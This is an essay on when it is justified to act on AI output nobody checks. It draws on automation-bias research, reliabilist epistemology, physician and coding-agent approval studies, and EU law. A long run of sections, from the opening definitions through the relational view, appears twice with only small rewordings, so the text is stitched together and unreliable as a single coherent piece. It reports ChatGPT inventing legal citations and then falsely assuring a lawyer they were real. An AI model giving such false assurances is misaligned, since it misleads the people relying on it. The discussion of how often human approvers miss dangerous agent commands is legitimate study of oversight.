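# Relying on AI output without checking each item: when it is justified

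## Reliance, trust and what could justify not checking

Unchecked reliance on AI means acting on a particular AI output that nobody has looked at. People do this whenever they let software file, forward, pay or publish something based on an AI answer that no person has read. Engineers who study how operators work with automatic equipment and philosophers who study when beliefs are justified have written for decades about what can take the place of checking.

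Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, and an AI system reads each one and assigns it to one of about 200 accounts, such as rent, software or machine repairs. A bookkeeper who opened every invoice to confirm the choice would be redoing most of the original job, so the company considers accepting the system's choices without checking each one.

*Reliance* means acting on a system's output, as the company does when it posts an invoice to the account the sorter picked. The sorter is one step in a *workflow*, a series of steps, some or all performed by AI, that turns an input (an emailed invoice) into a result (a paid bill and an entry in the books). If the company also gave the AI access to its mailbox, supplier database and bank connection, and let it choose its own next steps, the system would be an *agent*. The company's *error tolerance* is the highest error rate it will accept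 among unchecked invoices, say 1 in 100.

To learn whether the sorter meets that tolerance, bookkeepers can judge its choices on a few hundred invoices, a *validation sample*, before any choice takes effect. After launch they can check invoices drawn at random, an *audit sample*, to see whether the error rate has changed. Either sample is evidence only about invoices like the ones in it, so the company writes down its *operating conditions*, the range of inputs and circumstances for which it designed and tested the system, such as typed invoices in English. An *entry gate* tests each arriving invoice and turns away those outside that range. A *release rule* then determines which of the sorter's choices go out unchecked and which go to a bookkeeper. Passing an invoice to a bookkeeper is *escalation*, and the share of all invoices released unchecked is the *automation rate*. A *verifier* is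 a program or model that checks or scores the sorter's output, perhaps by comparing it with the account used for the same supplier last month. If the company buys a Polish subsidiary and starts receiving invoices in Polish, that is *distribution shift*, a change in the kinds of input compared with those in the test.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people and automatic equipment, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that another party, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Beliefs about the equipment shape this attitude, which in turn shapes the person's intention to rely on it, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. A bookkeeper may trust the invoice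 sorter and still post twelve invoices by hand because starting it up would take longer. She may also distrust it but accept its choices because the books close tonight. A survey showing that staff trust a system therefore doesn't establish how many of its wrong outputs they act on.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators relied too little on automation, rejecting automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Appropriate reliance* means using a system's output where it is right and not using it where it is wrong. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, splits appropriate reliance into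 two measurable rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

The definition is hard to apply to unchecked output, because nobody can accept the right invoices and reject the wrong ones without looking at each one. The company has to decide which kinds of invoice to leave unchecked. This requires what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning trust that follows the capabilities of particular functions instead of the system as a whole. A finance director who believes that the sorter is right 98% of the time may be correct about the average and still not know which invoices to hold back for checking.

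### Checking a process instead of its outputs

Someone who adds up a column on a pocket calculator does not redo the sum on paper, since the manufacturer tested the design and many users would have noticed wrong totals. A hospital's laboratory analyser, which measures substances such as glucose in blood, is closer to the invoice sorter because its accuracy can drift. Technicians run samples of known concentration through it at set intervals and hold back patients' results if the machine misses the known value, but they do not remeasure each patient's blood by hand. With both devices, people check the process that produces the outputs and accept each output because it came from that process.

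Comparing an AI that sorts invoices to a calculator makes the AI look more reliable than it is. A calculator treats every pair of numbers alike, so a few tests are good evidence that it will get the rest right. The AI can do well on one supplier's invoices and badly on the next supplier's, and its wrong answers look like its right ones.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, as Williams reports, lets a lawyer review AI output less closely when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. But hardly anyone has done the testing. Courts and bar associations have instead turned to training mandates, checklists and sign-offs, which Williams calls a category error. A completed course shows that staff were trained, but checking the process means finding out how often it produces wrong answers.

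### The reliabilist view: a good process is enough

Whether relying on unchecked AI output is justified depends on what justification requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes reliabilism as the view that any account of justification must take into account how reliable the process behind a belief is. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this idea to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism.

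A large computation has too many steps for any human to go through them all, as a mathematician can with a proof. The philosopher Paul Humphreys named this condition epistemic opacity. If justification required surveying every step, nobody could be justified in believing such a simulation's results, so Durán and Formanek conclude that the justification has to come from outside the computation. They hold that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computer simulation, where "reliable" means that the process tends to produce a high proportion of true results, not that it has had a lucky streak. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, one good espresso makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if the machine is reliable, but not if it is a bad machine that happened to work.

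Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable. The first is verification and validation, which means checking whether the program correctly computes its own mathematical model and whether the results match the world. The second is robustness analysis, which means checking whether differently built models agree. The other two are a history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own. For the invoice sorter, the validation sample would be the main evidence.

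The popular version of the view, that a good track record is enough, is therefore cruder than what its defenders hold. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and uses as a warning a 2016 system by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a system ranks one group above the other, which Durán reads, somewhat loosely, as roughly 95% of faces classified correctly. Either way, he denies that the score justifies calling anyone a criminal. Criminality depends on law and social circumstances, no accepted body of knowledge links it to the curve of a mouth, and developers can raise accuracy through their choice of data and settings. Invoices differ from faces in that what a company bought does determine the right account. But a sorter that had only learnt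 to recognise suppliers' logos would also score well until a supplier began to sell something new.

The best argument for reliabilism is that it sets a standard people can meet. Nobody surveys the inner steps of a large AI model, and requiring this would rule out nearly all use of computers in science. But the methods used to show that a process is reliable must be reliable themselves, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where that chain stops. The company's validation sample, for example, is only as good as the bookkeepers who marked it. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, counts opacity about errors among the view's three major challenges.

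### The relational view: the user needs grounds too

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, take accuracy for granted as a requirement and argue that it falls short. They ask whether a particular user, faced with a particular output, has adequate grounds to rely on it, verify it, contest it or leave it alone. Three conditions must all hold, and strength in one cannot make up for failure in another:

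- Epistemic humility: the system shows where its competence ends, in a form that the user can act on, and keeps doing so when the user asks again.
- Epistemic access: the user can inspect the evidence behind a claim, see why the system selected it, and challenge or correct the output.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice: the system does not discount people's knowledge or credibility because of who they are.

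Karnatak and colleagues' strongest point is that an error rate describes a long run of outputs, while a user acts on one. If one person accepts a correct answer after reading the evidence and another accepts it because the prose is fluent, both count equally as correct acceptances. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned two lawyers for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it said they were. On their analysis, the system failed twice, and a test of first answers alone would have missed the false confirmation.

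A reliabilist can answer that *Mata* does not separate the two views. The lawyers had no evidence that ChatGPT was reliable at finding case law, so their reliance was unjustified on either view. Reliabilism also rules out relying on another of the paper's examples, commercial legal research tools, because they gave hallucinated responses to between 17% and 33% of test queries. The résumé example is harder for a reliabilist to answer. Wilson and Caliskan's audit of three models, which Karnatak and colleagues discuss, changed only the names on otherwise identical résumés, and the models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the racial comparisons. A system could have a good overall record and still treat one group this way. A careful reliabilist can accommodate this, since measuring reliability group by group would expose the problem, but measurement would not give the rejected candidate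 anyone to complain to.

The reliabilist has a second reply, which seems to me the better one for unchecked use.

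## Reliance, trust and what could justify not checking

Unchecked reliance on AI means acting on an AI output that nobody has looked at. People do this whenever they let software file, forward, pay or publish something based on an AI answer that no person has read. Engineers who study how operators work with automatic equipment and philosophers who study when beliefs are justified have written about such reliance for decades, and both ask what can take the place of checking each output.

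An imaginary company receives 10,000 invoices a month, each of which belongs in one of about 200 accounts, such as rent, software or machine repairs. An AI system reads each invoice and picks the account. A bookkeeper who opened every invoice to confirm the choice would be redoing most of the original job, so the company considers accepting the system's choices without checking each one.

*Reliance* is acting on a system's output, such as posting an invoice to the account the system picked. The sorter is one step in a *workflow*, a series of steps that turns an input (an emailed invoice) into a result (a paid bill and an entry in the books), with AI performing some or all of the steps. The system would be an *agent* if the company also gave the AI access to its mailbox, supplier database and bank connection, and let it choose its next steps. The company's *error tolerance* is the highest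 error rate it will accept among unchecked invoices, say 1 in 100.

Bookkeepers can test whether the sorter meets that tolerance by checking a few hundred of its choices before any take effect. Those invoices form a *validation sample*. After launch, bookkeepers can check a random selection of invoices, called an *audit sample*, to see whether the error rate has changed. Either sample is evidence only about invoices like the ones in it, so the company writes down the system's *operating conditions*, the range of inputs and circumstances for which it designed and tested the system, such as typed invoices in English. An *entry gate* tests each arriving invoice and turns away those outside that range. A *release rule* then determines which of the sorter's choices go out unchecked and which go to a bookkeeper. Passing an invoice to a bookkeeper is *escalation*, and the share of all invoices released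 unchecked is the *automation rate*. A *verifier* is a program or model that checks or scores the sorter's output, perhaps by comparing the chosen account with the one used for the same supplier's last invoice. If the company buys a Polish subsidiary and starts receiving invoices in Polish, this is *distribution shift*, a change in the kinds of input compared with those in the test.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

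In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people and automatic equipment, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. They define trust as the attitude that another party, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Beliefs about the equipment shape this attitude, which in turn shapes the person's intention to rely on it, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. A bookkeeper may trust an invoice sorter but still post twelve invoices by hand because starting the sorter would take longer. She may also distrust it but accept its choices because she has to close the books tonight. A survey showing that staff trust a system therefore does not show how many of its wrong outputs they act on.

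People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Appropriate reliance* means using a system's output where it is right and not using it where it is wrong. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, Williams (2026) divides appropriate reliance into two measurable rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

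The definition is hard to apply to unchecked output, because a company can't accept the right invoices and reject the wrong ones without looking at each one. It has to decide instead which kinds of invoice to leave unchecked. This requires what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that follows the capabilities of particular functions rather than those of the whole system. A finance director who believes that the sorter is right 98% of the time may have the correct average and still not know which invoices to hold back for checking.

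### Checking a process instead of its outputs

Someone who adds up a column on a pocket calculator does not redo the sum on paper. The manufacturer tested the design, and many users would have noticed wrong totals. A hospital's laboratory analyser, which measures substances such as glucose in blood, is closer to the invoice sorter because its accuracy can drift. Technicians run samples of known concentration through it at set intervals, rather than measuring each patient's blood again by hand, and hold back patients' results if the machine misses the known value. With both devices, people check the process and accept each output because that process produced it.

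A calculator is a poor comparison for AI because it makes AI look better than it is. A calculator treats every pair of numbers alike, so a few correct results are good evidence that it will get others right. An AI that sorts invoices can do well on one supplier's and badly on the next supplier's, and its wrong answers look the same as its right ones.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, as Williams reports, lets a lawyer review AI output less closely when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. But hardly anyone has done the testing. Courts and bar associations have instead turned to training mandates, checklists and sign-offs, which Williams calls a category error. Checking a process, in the sense relevant here, means finding out how often it produces wrong answers, and a record of completed staff training doesn't show that.

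### The reliabilist view: a reliable process is enough

Whether relying on unchecked AI output is justified, and not just common or convenient, depends on what justification requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), reliabilists hold that any adequate account of justification has to mention how reliable the process behind a belief is. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this idea to computer simulations and call the result *computational reliabilism*.

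Durán and Formanek argue that the justification for believing a simulation's results has to come from outside the computation. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line, but a large computation has too many steps for anyone to see them all, let alone check them, a condition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys named epistemic opacity. If justification required surveying every step, nobody could be justified in believing the results. On Durán and Formanek's account, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computer simulation, meaning one that tends to produce a high proportion of true results and hasn't just had a lucky streak. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso today means tomorrow's is likely to be good if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

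Durán and Formanek draw evidence of reliability from four sources. They give the most weight to verification, which checks whether the program correctly computes its mathematical model, and validation, which checks whether the results match the world. The other three sources are robustness analysis, which compares differently built models to see whether they agree; the history of successful and failed implementations; and expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own. For the invoice sorter, most of the evidence would come from the validation sample.

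Defenders of this view require more than a good track record, although the popular version does not. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning and gives a cautionary example, a 2016 system by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. The system scored 0.954 on a standard measure. Durán reads this as roughly 95% of faces classified correctly, although the measure strictly concerns how well a system ranks one group above the other. Either way, he denies that the score justifies calling anyone a criminal. Criminality depends on law and social circumstances, no accepted body of knowledge links it to the curve of a mouth, and developers can raise accuracy through their choice of data and settings. The case for relying on an invoice sorter is stronger, because what a company bought does determine the right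 account. But a sorter that had only learnt to recognise suppliers' logos would also score well until a supplier began to sell something new.

The best argument for reliabilism is that people can meet its demands. Nobody surveys the inner steps of a large AI model, and requiring it would rule out much scientific computing. But the methods used to show that a process is reliable must themselves be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where that chain stops. The company's validation sample, for example, is only as good as the bookkeepers who marked it. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) names opacity about errors as one of three major challenges to the view.

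### The relational view: the user needs grounds too

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, presuppose accuracy and argue that it falls short. They ask whether a particular user, faced with a particular output, has adequate grounds to rely on it, verify it, contest it or leave it alone. Three conditions must all hold, and strength in one cannot make up for failure in another:

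- Epistemic humility: the system shows where its competence ends, in a form that the user can act on, and keeps doing so when the user asks again.
- Epistemic access: the user can inspect the evidence behind a claim, see why the system selected it, and challenge or correct the output.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice: the system does not discount people's knowledge or credibility because of who they are.

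The strongest point Karnatak and colleagues make is that an error rate describes a long run of outputs, while a user acts on one. A count of correct acceptances would not show whether a user had read the evidence or was persuaded by fluent prose. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case, a court sanctioned two lawyers for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it said they were. Karnatak and colleagues count both the invention and the false assurance as failures of humility, and a test of first answers alone would have missed the second.

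A reliabilist can reply that *Mata* does not help us choose between the two views. The lawyers had no evidence that ChatGPT was reliable at finding case law, so their reliance fails the reliabilist test as well. Relying on commercial legal research tools, another of the paper's examples, also fails it, because the tools gave hallucinated responses to between 17% and 33% of test queries. The résumé example is harder for a reliabilist to answer. Wilson and Caliskan's audit of three models, which Karnatak and colleagues discuss, changed only the names on otherwise identical résumés, and the models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the racial comparisons. A system could have a good overall record and still treat one group this way. A careful reliabilist can respond by measuring reliability for each group, which would expose the problem but would not give the rejected candidate anyone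 to complain to.

Warnings and citations help only if somebody reads them, and nobody does when output is used unchecked. They can also mislead a careful reader. Karnatak and colleagues themselves describe "misinformed deference", in which users attend closely to signals of reliability that do not track whether the system is right. To know whether a confidence score deserves attention, users must know how often high scores go with right answers, so they still need a track record.

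The relational side of trust still matters, because track records go out of date and someone has to be able to notice when they do. A supplier whose payment came late because the sorter misfiled its invoice should be able to object and have the entry corrected. If nobody watches the process, such a complaint may be the first sign of trouble.

The two views also conflict less often than their wording suggests. Karnatak and colleagues limit their framework to settings where outputs shape what people believe and how they reason, and say it is less applicable to low-stakes data points and operational signals. An account code on a stationery bill is a low-stakes data point, but the code on a disputed expense no longer is once a tax inspector treats it as evidence. For bulk work like coding stationery bills, a measured record, alongside a channel for complaints, can supply most of the justification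 for not checking each item, but it supplies much less for advice that one person will act on once.

### Which cases does a record cover?

The most serious difficulty for reliabilism is that a track record belongs to a type of process, but any single event belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the classic example. Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that it is one. The process that formed her belief counts as sight, as judging a tree from the shape of its leaves, and as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window glass). These types differ widely in reliability, and reliabilism needs a principled way to say which of them matters. Conee and Feldman call the prospects of finding one "worse than bleak".

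The invoice company has the same problem. Suppose the sorter misfiles 200 of the 10,000 invoices, or 2%. It gets 45 of the 9,000 invoices from known suppliers wrong (0.5%), and 155 of the 1,000 from new suppliers (15.5%). Both the 2% and the 15.5% error rates apply to an invoice from a new supplier. Splitting the invoices further by language or amount gives still more rates, until the groups are too small for any rate to mean much. In a well-known medical case, Durán recounts, IBM's Watson for Oncology had reported success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

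Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, offer a partial answer to the problem that a person's predicted probability depends on the group used to calculate it. They illustrate the problem with an old puzzle. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout, so the chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the group one puts him in. The data cannot show which figure is right for Alfred alone, but models that make many predictions can be tested on groups of cases. Roth and Tolbert call a model consistent with a group if its average predicted probability there matches the actual frequency within a small margin. When two models differ sharply over a sizeable share of cases, those cases form a group on which both can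 be tested. Comparing their predictions with the outcomes will show that at least one model is inconsistent with that group, and its makers can then correct it.

If one analyst predicts the sorter's errors from an invoice's language and another from how long the company has used the supplier, they may disagree about Polish invoices from old suppliers. Bookkeepers then check a sample of those invoices, and the analyst who was wrong has to revise. This method gives the company most of what it needs, because it cares about totals. A patient or a defendant, like Alfred, cares about a single case. The method also doesn't help with kinds of invoice the company has never received.

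Williams is more pessimistic about text. He holds that statistical methods do not apply to generated legal documents, because each is a particular piece of writing rather than a draw from a fixed collection. That looks too strong, because one can have a tool write 500 briefs of the same kind and count those with an invented citation. It is far easier, though, to agree on what an error is with invoices, because they have a closed list of accounts.

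### Four questions to answer first

The company does not have to solve the generality problem for all human belief. It has to state, before it sees the results, which invoices its record covers. Then it needs to know how often the system errs, on which inputs, who or what would notice, and what an error costs. For any one kind of invoice the answers multiply:

expected loss = number of invoices × error rate × share of errors that nobody notices × cost of an unnoticed error

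| Kind of invoice | Number | Error rate | Errors | Share unnoticed | Cost of each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known suppliers | 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 | 20% | $20 | $180 |
| New suppliers | 1,000 | 15.5% | 155 | 80% | $200 | $24,800 |

A tenth of the invoices account for more than 99% of the loss, which can't be inferred from the 2% average. The error rates in such a table are estimated from samples, so each has a margin of error.

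The column for unnoticed errors is usually the hardest to fill in. Williams separates errors of commission from errors of omission. A false citation is an error of commission, and a reader can look it up. A controlling precedent missing from the draft is an error of omission. Nothing in the output points to an omission, so a reader has to redo the work to find it. Similarly, if the sorter ignores the second page of an invoice, the posting looks normal. Human reviewers would miss some of these omissions too.

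When a single error could be ruinous, the average expected harm can be a poor guide to whether checking is needed. If one misfiled invoice could bankrupt a company, multiplying the loss by its tiny probability gives an acceptable average but the wrong decision. Humphreys raised a related objection to reliabilism: one egregious error can undo a system's claim to be reliable even when it barely changes the error rate. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, a velocity figure grew too large for its 16-bit number, and the rocket destroyed itself. Durán replies that such errors arise where some check was missing or inadequate, and that formal verification would have caught this one. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't much help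 someone who has to decide before the launch whether to rely on the software.

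## What human review of every item costs and catches

The usual alternative to relying on unchecked output is to have a person review every item before anyone acts on it. Reviewers cost money and miss errors, so a company deciding whether it needs them has to compare the cost of their checks with the losses the checks prevent, as well as judge how good the AI is.

### When a check pays for itself

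Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *q* the chance that a reviewer catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of one check. Without a check, the expected loss on each item is p × L. With a check, the company pays c every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so its expected cost is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Subtracting one from the other gives the condition under which a check pays:

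p × q × L > c

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, and each check takes five minutes of a bookkeeper's time at $48 an hour, or $4. If an uncaught error costs $200, a check saves 0.02 × 0.7 × $200 = $2.80 on average, which is less than it costs. Checking saves money only when an uncaught error costs more than about $286. At $1,000 per error, for example, a check saves $14 on average.

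The invoice company's two kinds of invoice fall far to either side of the line. Allowing for errors that someone would notice later anyway, an average error costs it $4 on an invoice from a known supplier and $160 on one from a new supplier. With the same $4 check and the same 70% catch rate, a month of review comes out as follows:

| Invoices reviewed | Cost of checks | Loss prevented | Net gain |
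|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 from known suppliers | $36,000 | $126 | −$35,874 |
| 1,000 from new suppliers | $4,000 | $17,360 | $13,360 |
| All 10,000 | $40,000 | $17,486 | −$22,514 |

Reviewing everything costs more than twice what it saves, although reviewing the new suppliers' invoices is well worth it.

The rule leaves out reviewers' false alarms. A bookkeeper who moves a correctly coded invoice to the wrong account adds an error, and if the sorter's error rate is 2%, she sees 49 correctly coded invoices for every miscoded one. If she fixes 70% of the errors but miscodes more than 1 in 70 of the correct invoices, the books end up with more errors than they had before her review.

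Comparing the cost of review with the losses it prevents also requires a monetary value for each loss. A company can calculate the cost of a late payment, but any figure for a wrongful arrest or a missed cancer is a moral judgement, and the result of the comparison can depend on it.

When errors come in groups, a check can be worth more or less than p × q × L. Suppose a new supplier sends 50 invoices and the sorter puts them all in the same wrong account. A reviewer who catches the first can correct the other 49 at once, which makes that check worth far more. But if the wrong account looks plausible to her, she will probably pass all 50, even though a 70% catch rate suggests she would stop 35.

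### Why reviewers miss errors

People can overestimate q more easily than the other three quantities, because nothing shows at the time that an error was missed. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for people's tendency to defer to an automatic system and examine the evidence less closely themselves. Someone may fail to act because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice even when other evidence plainly contradicts it.

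In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained why reviewing is difficult even for a conscientious person. In industrial plants and on flight decks, engineers installed automatic control because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was working, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and that judgement is a poor standard if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

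Boredom makes checking harder. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Not all of this applies to office work. An invoice doesn't change while the bookkeeper reads it, and she can code it at least as well as the sorter can, so her task is possible, though still dull. At the known suppliers' error rate of 0.5%, she would read 199 correct entries for each wrong one. A better AI also weakens the case for review because it lowers p and is likely to lower q as well, since a reviewer who rarely finds an error has less reason to look hard.

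### Physicians with AI advice that is sometimes wrong

The most careful recent measurements come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

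Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Three of the flawed group's six recommendations contained errors, so if those three cases accounted for the whole gap, scores on them fell by about 28 points on average. Trained physicians with time to think still let many errors through. All the physicians had AI advice and training, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done better without AI or whether the training helped.

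Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came closer to measuring q. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physician then judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and gave a final answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

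In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's error, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These groups are small and the citations were not assigned at random, so some of the difference may come from questions where the wrong answer was more plausible. Even so, a careful reviewer would look for a supporting citation, and physicians gave up the right answer more often when there seemed to be one.

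The physicians clearly gained from CORA, but a rough calculation from the paper's counts suggests that their review made CORA's answers less accurate overall. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, while the physicians' final answers were right in 82.6%. The physicians ended up with the right answer on 31 of CORA's 92 errors, a q of about 0.34, but they gave a wrong final answer on 67 other occasions when CORA had given them the right one. Accepting every answer unread would have produced 92 errors instead of 128. False alarms clearly outnumbered catches here, but multiple-choice questions leave out most of what a dermatologist does, so this result does not justify using medical advice from AI without review.

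Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

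Reviewers can also accept incorrect output that they distrust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance implies that this can happen.

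Some studies report much lower figures. Medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In the trial behind *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. Both percentages count all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so they measure the total harm from deference. That harm stays small when an AI seldom errs, even if reviewers miss most of its errors.

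Better presentation can help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. Half saw a chatbot's recommendations alongside its general accuracy record and a traffic-light rating for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other AI models supplied the ratings, so the physicians partly benefited from a second check by software.

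### Approving an agent's requests

People who supervise an agent make many more decisions, and smaller ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

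A careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If 1 request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests. To measure what share of dangerous requests reviewers catch, one must know which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic planted one. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, a decline one would expect from Bainbridge's account of vigilance.

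Anthropic published these numbers to support replacing the requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in manual review looking bad. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. People who do may well perform better, though they would have to improve a lot to reach 70%.

If a reviewer catches 13.6% of errors (q = 0.136) and 2% of items contain a $1,000 error, checking saves an average of $2.72 per item. That would not justify a $4 check, but it would justify a click, which might cost ten cents. The click becomes a problem when a manager counts it as careful review. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.6%, which is within the invoice company's tolerance of 1 in 100, but one who catches 13.6% cuts it only to 1.7%, which is still above that tolerance.

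Users seem to give more thought to larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the rejected plans must have been harmless but not what the user wanted. Still, the difference is a reason to ask people about a few consequential choices and leave routine commands to other protections, such as a sandbox (a closed environment where the agent can do little damage). Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

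### What European law requires

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that a human reviewer protects people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

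Article 14 of the EU AI Act scales human oversight to the risk and context, and generally doesn't require anyone to check each output. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law treats this as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. Two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91%. But two people who defer to the same AI output aren't independent, and may do little better than one.

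These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The duties take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts some unreviewed decisions. Its Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This can cover a refused loan but not an account code on a stationery bill. The GDPR may change, but *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital-rights campaign group EDRi, reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. The Council of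 the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on data protection changes in October, but these are not yet law.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does. An agency could satisfy the literal wording of such a rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the computer recommends. British and EU regulators have said that human involvement must be "meaningful" and that a rubber stamp does not count, but Green found no policy that defined "meaningful" precisely.

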